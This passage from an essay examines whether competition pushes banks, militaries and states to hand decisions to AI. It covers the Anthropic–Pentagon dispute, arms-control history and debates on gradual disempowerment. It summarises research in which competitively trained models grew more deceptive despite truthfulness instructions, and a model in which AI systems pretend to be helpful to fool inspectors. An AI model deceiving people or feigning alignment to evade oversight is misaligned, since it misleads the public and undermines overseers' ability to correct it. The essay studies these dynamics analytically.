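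Amodei gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought that AI-driven surveillance threatened basic liberties and that the law had not caught up with it. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, in that he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough. He had offered to help make it reliable, and the Pentagon had declined.

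The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached a deal for classified work that same day, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google and xAI later signed contracts as well.

Courts have split over whether the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, confirmed that the formal letter arrived on 4 March. Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). On 25 September,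 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Contractors that use Anthropic's models in federal work face legal risk until the company wins, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned its clients in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

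The supplier that set limits on use lost the work, and suppliers that accepted "all lawful purposes" got it. That looks like selection against caution, but several details complicate that interpretation.

OpenAI says it has the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This promise is weaker than it first appears, because the Pentagon's directive has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. OpenAI relies more on running its models in data centres, under its own safeguards, and not aboard weapons. That would rule out a drone that has to make its own decisions when its signal is jammed. It less clearly rules out a model that picks targets from a data centre and sends them to drones that still have a signal, though OpenAI says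 its staff and monitoring would prevent that.

The Pentagon may also have wanted to control its supplier more than to keep up with China. It argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and a government without rivals could make the same argument. Lin's finding of retaliation also supports this explanation. But MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. It could therefore have moved the work to a less restrictive company through ordinary purchasing decisions, without a blacklist.

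Rivalry did play some part. OpenAI said it signed partly because potential adversaries were increasingly using AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, since soldiers would suffer if its maker fell behind the frontier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That risk is a reason to have several suppliers, but not to drop the limits.

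The most telling evidence comes from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, the day after the ban. The Pentagon went on using Claude in the war for months. In September Michael said that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, including everything in Maven, the military's main system for organizing intelligence. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, Claude was still part of Maven and in use against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using it. Amodei had said in February that, to his knowledge, the two limits had never held back the military's use of Claude. If he was right, the Pentagon replaced a supplier whose caution had not yet hindered the armed forces, in case it later did.

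Anthropic did not shrink either. The company estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but its record share sale went ahead on 19 November. The next day, Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms also ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, a much longer list than the two exceptions Amodei described (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

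### Falling behind without fighting

Governments also fear losing the economic race. In September 2026, after Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He said this even though his government had just agreed to talks with China on the subject. *Winning the Race*, the administration's July 2025 AI plan, had already argued that the United States had to win because the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

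A country, like a company, can compete without taking people out of decisions. But a government in a race with rivals would probably see a rule that a loan officer must read every file as one more thing slowing the country down.

How quickly a country would suffer from falling behind in AI depends on how much AI raises growth. If two economies start level and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the slower one takes about 71 years to fall to half the size of its rival, which is too slow to make any cabinet feel forced to act. If AI let the rival grow by 12 per cent a year, it would take a little over seven years. Leaders who talk as though a few months' delay would be ruinous are assuming roughly that kind of growth, which AI has not yet produced in any economy.

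### Weapons that states gave up

Military rivalry does not always decide what states do, since they have sometimes given up useful weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. This did not put the United States at a disadvantage, because germs are hard to aim and it already had nuclear weapons. States had a use for chemical weapons too, but by 2023 every country that had declared a stockpile had destroyed it under inspection. Syria's use of sarin in 2013 shows that the ban on chemical weapons does not hold everywhere.

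Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because nobody doubts that they work. No state has used one in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but not why the United States didn't use them against North Vietnam, which had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. A sceptic would reply that North Vietnam's allies, the Soviet Union and China, had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may have restrained the United States there too.

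The way nuclear states control launches bears most directly on human oversight. American crews follow a two-person rule, under which nobody can launch alone, and many warheads stay locked until a code arrives. These precautions slow a launch, and minutes might matter more in nuclear war than in any other kind. States could accept the delay partly because they had made a fast response less necessary. A country with missiles on submarines can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so it does not have to fire within minutes of a warning. The Soviet Union came closest to automation with Perimeter, a system meant to order a counterattack if a strike killed the leadership. Historians report that even Perimeter left the last decision to officers in a bunker. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

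Militaries are more willing to keep people in charge of decisions when they can survive the delay. A nuclear power with missile submarines can afford to wait because the submarines would survive a first strike and could still retaliate, but a ship with ten missiles approaching has no comparable protection.

### Whether states die often enough

The third premise depends on what happens to competitors that fall behind. In the United States, about one firm in twelve closes each year. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains much of world politics by competition, accepted that very few states die.

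Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about three quarters of them by force. Violent deaths almost stopped after 1945, and Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

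Even in the more violent period, the states with the worst methods did not reliably die out. Fazal found that the states most at risk were buffers between two rivals, each of which feared that the other would take the buffer first. Poland lost its independence in the eighteenth century and again in 1939, largely because of its location. Governments cannot copy a better location, so the surviving states learn nothing from this kind of selection about how much to delegate.

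States can lose territory or their government without ceasing to exist. Russia has taken part of Ukraine, and since 1945 victors have more often replaced a government than abolished a country. Fazal herself has warned since the invasion of Ukraine that conquest may be returning. The norm against conquest depends on powerful states and could weaken, which would strengthen selection among states.

Selection can also work much faster inside an army. Ukraine awards its drone units points for hits that they confirm on video, and the units spend the points on more drones. A unit that adopts better guidance therefore gains drones within months, leaving fewer for units that don't. If autonomous targeting proved better under jamming, it could spread this way without any general deciding that people should stop choosing targets. A ministry designed this system, which is probably the closest that any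 state comes to Alchian's market.

The third premise is true of states chiefly because they fear their rivals, and so copy them and anticipate what they will do. Waltz expected states to imitate the most successful military powers well before defeat forced them to, and Dafoe's argument about military competition also allows for this. States can also feel more pressure than the facts justify. In the late 1950s many American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful and that America was in the lead. Photographs would help less with autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from above as one that doesn't.

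## Whether well-designed AI would remove the pressure

The pressure on banks and armies to delegate to AI comes from their rivals. The fourth premise is that this pressure would persist even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

1. Aligned AI serves its operator.
2. The operator is competing with others.
3. If an AI system recommends restraint and restraint costs ground, the operator can overrule the system or replace it with one that makes no such recommendation.
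4. Operators who do this grow or find imitators, so the AI systems in use come to be the ones that suit the competition.

Suppose the bank's lending system correctly reports that loan officers prevent errors that would ruin some borrowers, and recommends keeping the officers. The bank can still dismiss them without any system disobeying anyone. Borrowers bear most of the harm from the errors, so a board that is losing customers can read the report and dismiss the officers anyway. If the system repeats the recommendation every quarter, the bank can buy another system, and a supplier who wants the bank's business will leave the recommendation out.

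The argument assumes that operators will turn down good advice. It also doesn't show that anyone loses control when a system serves them faithfully. Experiments so far mainly address the last step, that competition shapes the mix of systems.

### Twenty agents with the same model

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues, describes a market for AI agents that all ran on one unchanging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The 20 agents each started with 1,000 units of currency. In every round, they all got the same arithmetic problem, multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong.

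In one version of the market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they produced (a short piece of text, often part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. The researchers replaced it with a new agent that used an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model wrote the altered copies, and its instructions didn't mention the market. The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

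A third, neutral version had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
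| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At the start, an average agent in the market that charged for tokens paid about 309 units to earn 100, so it would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents lasted longer if their prompts discouraged them from writing anything down. Near the end, prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the market that fined errors included "Double-check your calculations". Accuracy had no price in the token market, but it collapsed there because the model needs to write out its working to get hard sums right. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

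The neutral version helps to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Accuracy also rose in that version, to 67 per cent, perhaps because the model tends to make a prompt longer and more careful each time it rewrites one, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The climb from 37 to 94 per cent therefore overstates the effect of selection, and it is better to compare 94 with 67. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence, because rewriting, if it had any effect of its own, raised accuracy.

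Every agent that kept silent in the token market was following its prompt, and the underlying model did not change. The model's developer therefore could not have prevented the result by making the agents more obedient. This supports the last step of the argument fairly well.

The market was unusual, though, because customers kept paying 100 units for wrong answers, which most real customers would stop doing. Pilgrim and colleagues expect trouble mainly where people cannot check the work or don't bother to, which applies more to a bank's refusals of sound businesses than to its bad loans. They tested one model on one kind of task, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and did not let the agents trade or communicate. They also did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, as most real markets do in some form.

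The effect of selection can also depend heavily on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents played a donation game for ten generations and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. These results count against any claim that design makes no difference. However, the agents knew the rules and the experiment had no version without selection for comparison, so the way each model tends to rewrite strategies may explain some of the change.

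### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI model simulated the members of an audience and chose between the competing texts. El and Zou then trained the two writing models on the simulated audience's reactions.

| Task | Gain in the competition | Change in behaviour |
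|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so 188.6 per cent more disinformation could still mean a small share of all posts. But the increases occurred even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. A company that tracked only sales would see a 6.3 per cent improvement and might never check whether its model had become less truthful.

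A model that lies after being told to be truthful is less aligned than it was before the training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that competition can undo alignment, which is different from the fourth premise. A bank that trained its system on how many applicants accept its offers could end up with a system that misdescribes the loans. The selection explanation is about what would happen if AI stayed aligned, and these results give some reason to doubt that firms in a close contest would keep it aligned.

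Neither experiment included a firm, a board that could ask why the answers had become so short, customers who could remember a lie and shop elsewhere, or a court. Nobody in either experiment handed a decision to a machine, so the results provide no direct evidence about human oversight. The speed of the results also depended on the set-up. Pilgrim and colleagues removed bankrupt agents at once and copied successful prompts in seconds, whereas a bank can lose customers for decades before it closes.

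### When behaviour that helps people survives

AI that benefited people in general, not just its operator, might compete well if people rewarded it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology work out when that would happen. They call such behaviour "aligned", by which they mean good for humanity rather than faithful to an operator, so "helpful" is clearer here.

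Their model follows families of AI systems that share software and equipment. A helpful system uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, for example by maintaining public infrastructure, which leaves less for copying itself. A self-directed system uses all its resources to copy itself. In each generation, which lasts one cycle of training and deployment, a shock such as a fault in the shared software hits the whole family with probability p. After a shock, the systems need somebody to restore them. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. AI may also be able to restore itself, and h is its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's.

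In normal times, an entirely self-directed family grows fastest. But if it depends on people for repairs and they restore only helpful systems, it dies out at the first shock. Helpful behaviour works like insurance, which costs a little every year and prevents ruin in a bad one. Because growth compounds, the family that does best in the long run buys some. If people offer repairs but no other reward, and s is above one half, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest is

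f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a service that costs 10 per cent of a system's resources, the formula gives the following shares.

| How accurately people choose what to restore (s) | AI's own capacity for repair, relative to people's (h) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
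| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | One tenth | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

At these values, helpful behaviour disappears once AI's capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of people's, however well people choose. AI is still far from able to do without people at that point. Helpful behaviour also disappears if people choose too carelessly, even when AI depends on them completely.

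People can do much better by rewarding helpful systems in normal times as well. If the extra reward makes up for the growth a system loses by helping, the fastest-growing family is helpful all the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward worth about 11 per cent of a system's normal growth would be enough. The reward has to go to the systems that earned it. If the bank's lending system makes a town more prosperous, every lender in the town gains, so the bank keeps a lead only if borrowers know its system was responsible and bring the bank their business.

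Punishing bad behaviour can backfire if the penalty is too heavy. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge a tenth of all systems and cut the growth of those they judge self-directed. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, while pretending convincingly reduces it by 15 per cent. Real helpfulness is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A lower penalty is too weak to change anything, and a higher one makes pretending the best strategy, because inspectors sometimes punish a helpful system by mistake but never catch a good pretender.

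These gains can also vanish when the controls end. If people then treat all systems alike, and serving people reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent per generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones falls by 5 per cent each generation. After 50 generations, which equal one human generation in the model, the ratio is about 8 per cent of its starting value.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of p, h or s. They also leave out the companies that develop and deploy AI. This is a serious omission for the selection explanation, because a bank chooses a lending system for its own reasons. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that AI would keep benefiting people simply because it once depended on them. For the benefits to continue, people have to be able to tell which systems help them, and the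 systems have to need what people offer in return.

### Where an aligned firm would turn on its shareholders

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a production web of automated companies that eventually uses up what people need to live. Christiano replied by asking what would be wrong with a world full of AI that serves its operators, which is the kind operators want. He accepted that an aligned firm would automate everything and trade with other automated firms as efficiently as it could, but he asked when such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Shareholders need to eat and breathe, he argued, so if food or oxygen became scarce, their aligned systems would work on securing it.

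He also asked why an aligned chief executive, human or AI, would not tell the board where things were heading. The catastrophe in Critch's story is bad for everybody, so every company would have a reason to raise the alarm.

Critch might reply that a company which spends money on people will lose to one that reinvests everything. Christiano thought this pressure far too weak to matter. He supposed that the average owner saves 99 per cent of income and another saves only 95 per cent, spending the rest on human purposes. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he reckoned, the second owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller still:

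10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

By then, the owner who spends five times as much on people is 6,900 times richer, but her share of the economy has fallen by about 31 per cent. Competition of this sort would take a very long time to remove her.

In the calculation, spending the proceeds on people barely affects a firm's ability to compete, because the money comes out of income the firm has already earned. Having people approve decisions one by one can do serious harm, because it slows the firm down while a rival is serving the customer. Christiano's argument is strong against the claim that competition would stop firms from benefiting their owners, but it doesn't show that a firm could keep loan officers approving each decision and still compete.

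Critch answered that the board would gradually stop checking. At first the automated chief executive meets the board often, which keeps the company close to what the board wants. Then the board decides that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead, wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. On this account, the company drifts away from what its board would have wanted because the system obeys an instruction that competition led the board to give.

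Christiano thought such a system was plainly misaligned. If it keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, or if the owners can recover their property only by checking every day, it fails at exactly what alignment research is trying to achieve. Critch had already argued, in the comment that described the board, that alignment comes in degrees. He pointed out that even a number very close to 1, such as 0.9999, becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a company only if each small departure builds on the last and nobody ever corrects one.

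Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much effort a check would take. If a small team could bring the system back into line in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and Critch's worry was about competition. If it took a large part of the effort that had gone into training the system, Christiano was right to call it a failure of design. For an ordinary company, the effort may well be small. A board that meets its automated chief executive once a month loses little time, just as an officer who reads one file in twenty adds only a dollar to the cost of each loan. It would be odd for competition to remove a check that takes so little effort, unless the system's decisions had become too complicated for the board to follow.

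Critch went on to describe people who care only about growth, whose methods other companies copy until those methods dominate. He noted that these people's technology is aligned with them, even though they are at odds with human survival. Christiano asked why their methods would be superior, since someone who cares about human flourishing can invest just as efficiently. The exchange did not settle the matter, and Critch proposed to sort out the confusion in a later post.

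### The case for handing over

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, goes further than Christiano and questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these ways. A government that relied on it might be better at achieving what its citizens want, which would increase their effective control. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over control to AI could be a grave mistake if we had strong evidence that the AI was aligned.

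He also expects aligned AI to warn people before anything irreversible happens. If technical alignment is solved, presidents and chief executives can have truthful AI advisers of superhuman ability, and will want them because nobody wishes to lose power by accident. These advisers would tell them that the current course ends in their own disempowerment. Because there are so few of these leaders, he expects them to be able to coordinate once they know. The process is also gradual, so people could study it as it unfolded and use AI to help them respond.

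Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper and called them very rough, so the figure is better read as a rough indication of his view than as a precise estimate.

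His point about warnings weakens the selection explanation. The fast version of that explanation depends on boards and ministers acting on their beliefs about rivals, and some of those beliefs are false. A truthful AI adviser could tell a board that its rival is growing because of cheap credit, not because it dismissed its loan officers. Aligned AI would remove the pressure that comes from such mistakes. But the adviser would also have to tell the board when a rival is gaining by delegating to AI, so the rest of the pressure would remain.

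An AI adviser also has to be good at the subject it advises on. In the discussion of Critch's post, one participant imagined military AI systems that are loyal to their governments but poor at bargaining. In good faith, they advise a commitment to retaliate instantly, and they start a war that moves too quickly for anyone to stop. A critic found it implausible that AI capable enough to run a war would be so bad at forecasting one. But the Patriot crews in Iraq trusted software that tracked missiles well but was bad at recognizing friendly aircraft. Governments could likewise trust a loyal AI system with a task it does badly.

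Leaders may also prefer not to hear the warning. One respondent to Davidson asked why politicians so often appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson himself built the best case he could that people could lose power even if the alignment problem were solved. In his scenario, customers like AI that flatters them and their political side. Developers find that truthful AI makes them look bad and stop offering it on some subjects. Governments want systems that justify what they are already doing. Eventually, the people who run the companies no longer have a truthful system to consult either.

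This is the most plausible form of the argument's third step, because it assumes only that people pick the adviser they like. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected. He still doubted that honest AI would be at such a large disadvantage in the market, since AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and companies could keep an honest version for themselves.

One of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a different objection, which is that alignment is likely to reduce performance. If safe systems perform much worse than unsafe ones, firms may know how to align AI but not do it because their rivals don't. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand over power to misaligned AI, but he doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long. If it is reasonably well aligned, people can set millions of copies to work on improving alignment,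 and safety should then reduce performance less. If it is badly aligned, the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

If using a safer system puts firms at only a small disadvantage, they would lose ground only over decades, through slower growth, which leaves time for research to close the gap. But their managers could switch to a less safe one next year.

### Faithful to whom

Kulveit replied that Davidson's argument relied too heavily on the word "alignment". If it means that AI carries out the considered wishes of all humanity, then aligned AI would of course prevent disempowerment. But the word usually means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without gross errors. Kulveit thought AI aligned in this sense could still disempower people without concentrating power in a few hands. Davidson disagreed and said that with such AI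 he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Kulveit expects the AI systems of a company or a state to serve the institution, not the people at the top of it. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organization often serves it more than they control it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a say in the taxes and could spend the money. The office still collects in the king's name, but today's king controls neither the taxes nor the spending.

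Other participants objected that British kings did not lose their power by slow drift. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits on the crown. Later kings gave up the rest partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The history is a poor model for a painless transfer of power to obedient machines, but it does show that an office can keep its formal authority for centuries after losing any real influence.

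A government also has to decide whose orders its AI will follow. Kulveit argues that if the systems serve the state as a whole, officials will end up approving whatever the systems produce. If they serve a president personally, he argues, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and other institutions and citizens will fight it. Davidson asked what would lead governmental AI to disregard officeholders, and why they wouldn't foresee this and change its goals. He also asked why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people.

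Those questions are hard to answer for a government with a clear chain of command, but easier for the bank. Its lending system follows a policy that the board approved under a regulator's rules, and a supplier's engineers interpreted both. No particular person gives the system orders, so it can keep following the policy for years after anyone last asked whether the policy was good.

Competition can also shape what people want before they instruct an AI system. Kulveit points out that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with very little money, influence some of the richest readers in the world. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it will affect what they want, and a faithful system will then carry out those wishes. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. A second respondent answers that people already run companies that compete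 to publish clickbait, and that obedient AI would help them publish more of it.

### An AI representative for everyone

One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative that serves only them. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues recommends developing such systems. Kulveit thinks they would help somewhat but doubts that they would solve the problem, because companies and governments would have representatives too.

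For illustration, he supposes that individuals account for 60 per cent of the purposeful action in the world, and companies and states for 20 per cent each. If only individuals got AI representatives, their share would grow, but nobody has explained how to keep the technology from companies and states. If everyone gets them, those who can pay for more computing power will have more capable ones.

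A bank sued by a borrower can already hire better lawyers, but both sides have to think with human brains, so a clever borrower with a good case can sometimes outwit a large legal department. Once AI does the thinking, the borrower has a cheap model, while the bank can run the most powerful one for as long as it likes. Kulveit would expect the borrower to lose even if both models were perfectly faithful to their users.

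He adds that companies have more to gain from the change. A company has to spread its thinking over many employees, who misunderstand one another and forget things. AI systems that share information without friction would solve that problem. An individual does not have this problem, since one brain already runs one person quite well. Millions of representatives with different clients would also find it harder to work together than a single company's systems would, even if the company's model were no better than anyone else's.

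Kulveit admits that no theory predicts how differences in intelligence affect what each side gets from a negotiation. His group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. The argument also treats companies as separate from people, although a bank that grows stronger at its borrowers' expense benefits whoever directs it. Even if AI represents them faithfully, ordinary people could therefore become weaker relative to institutions while someone at the institutions keeps control, which is close to the concentration of power that Davidson predicts.

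### Whether control through an agent is control

Much of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of "aligned". If it means serving the operator, alignment makes delegation safer and so more attractive to the operator. Christiano expects aligned firms to be fully automated, and Davidson expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making. The critics of the fourth premise therefore accept its claim that good design would not keep people involved in decisions.

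If "aligned" means good for people at large, the bank's system would take a borrower's ruin into account even when the bank loses nothing by it. The bank would then have a reason to buy a more obedient system, and could do so unless the law forbade such systems or no supplier sold them. AI aligned in this sense could relieve the pressure only if competitors had no alternative, and the relief would then come from coordination as much as from design.

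The other disagreement is about whether someone who acts through a faithful agent is still in control. People often are. A client who has her lawyer settle a case doesn't write the letters herself, but the lawyer stops if she tells him to, and she can dismiss him. The king can neither stop the tax authority nor dismiss it. By the same standard, a board controls its automated bank if a new instruction changes the lending and the board could replace the system, even if nobody on the board has read a loan file in ten years.

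The board's position is less secure than it used to be, though. Human oversight protects the board in case the system is unfaithful. Without it, the board has to rely on other AI systems to check whether the first is still faithful. Someone who is certain that AI is aligned will see little value in that protection, while someone who is uncertain will want to keep it but will be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so.

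The fourth premise therefore holds as a claim about delegation, but it is much weaker as a claim that all people would lose control. Aligned AI would leave influence with whoever instructs it, and most people would instruct nothing more powerful than a cheap AI representative. The board could still order its system to bring back the loan officers, and the system would do so that afternoon, but the rival would still be answering applicants in a minute.

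## Whether different owners would act differently

The fifth premise is that the pressure to delegate to AI would be the same under any owner. For example, a lender losing applicants to an automated rival would supposedly face the same pressure if its customers, its loan officers or the city it serves bought it. That is plausible for a single lender, but less so if one owner also takes over its rivals.

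### Income, decisions and control

An owner may have a *right to income*, which is a claim on the company's profits. She may have a *right to decide*, for example by voting for directors. And she may have *practical control*, the ability to change what the company actually does. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed that large American companies had already separated ownership from control. At the bank, the three could be divided like this:

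| Person | Right to income | Right to decide | Practical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver whose pension fund holds shares | Yes | No, the fund votes | No |
| Member of the board | Not as a director | Yes | As long as the board understands the lending |
| Loan officer before automation | No | Only within the bank's policy | Some, over the loans she reads |

In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke similarly distinguishes between who controls AI systems and who captures the returns. An owner can keep the income long after losing control, though the ownership explanation often treats the two as one question.

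Suppose one family owns the whole bank. They used to discuss large loans with the head of lending. After the automated system takes over, they meet its supplier every quarter, then once a year, and eventually they only read the accounts. Their dividends go up. They can still order changes, but they no longer know enough to say which policy to change.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects this to become common. He argues that investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more and can concentrate on one business. Ownership mainly protects investors against the worst abuses. Companies run by AI would move faster and be harder to understand, so people could still own the economy in name after losing practical power over it.

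Tom Davidson disagrees with much of this, but one of his examples illustrates it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he doubts that competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves. He argues that he could compete just as well by letting his AI systems make him as much money as possible without oversight. He would keep all the income and choose how to spend it, but he would have no part in deciding how his systems earned it.

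The family could also lose control while understanding the lending system perfectly. They might want the loan officers back and know that the bank would obey, but not give the order because they expect it would lose them half their borrowers. Better reporting would help owners who don't understand their company, but not those who understand it and are afraid of a competitor.

### Competition as a force on owners

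Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that competition drove factory owners to work people, including children, to exhaustion, whether the individual capitalist was good or bad. In a passage quoted by the website In Defence of Marxism, he wrote that free competition made the laws of capitalist production "a coercive force external to him". A kind factory owner who shortened the working day would have higher costs than a cruel one who did not.

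Marx cited an 1863 petition in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked for a law on child labour because competition kept any of them from limiting it alone. Dario Amodei used the same reasoning when he asked for a law that would make every AI developer wait before using new models for research. Parliament did pass laws that shortened the working day, and the factories remained privately owned. Marx's example supports the fifth premise in two ways, because good owners could not resist competitive pressure alone and a common rule relieved it without changing the owners.

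The political theorist Chiara Cordelli applies a similar argument to investors. *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (2025) criticizes socialists for focusing on how owners treat workers and neglecting how societies decide what to invest in. Her later essay for the Blog of the APA, *Who Controls the Future?* (2026), gives the example of car-sharing companies. Investors value these companies at billions of dollars because they expect them to dominate the market. Their money helps the companies achieve that dominance, and gives them the means and a reason to block alternatives such as better public transport.

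In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli argues that nobody decides on this future, because no single investor can set the direction of investment and investors as a group have no shared plan. She calls this "the rule of none". She also argues that if investors have to cut labour costs to survive in the long run, workers are subject to market competition rather than to investors' whims, and investors are subject to it too.

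Cordelli doesn't think sharing capital more equally would solve this. Even if every citizen had the same power to invest, the future would still emerge from millions of uncoordinated private choices. It wouldn't be enough for workers to own their firms either. She wants citizens to plan investment democratically, with a central agency to set broad priorities, public banks to allocate credit and local bodies to turn the priorities into projects. People would still choose their own jobs and what to buy.

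Her objection to the present system is mainly moral. Citizens cannot see their society as something they made together or as an expression of what they value, which she calls alienation. She imagines a trustworthy computer that makes your most important decisions, such as whether to have children, in ways you could reasonably accept. She argues that something would still be missing, because your life would not be your own work. If she is right, owners who delegate everything to AI lose something even when the results are good.

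The argument is less useful for measuring how much freedom owners have. A bank that is the only lender in town has considerable power over its borrowers, even if it can't control the interest rates it pays in the capital markets. Cordelli's account also makes the loss of control look less new. If nobody directs investment today, AI cannot take that control away from people, though it could still remove the loan officers and managers who shape individual decisions.

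### Whether private ownership creates the competition

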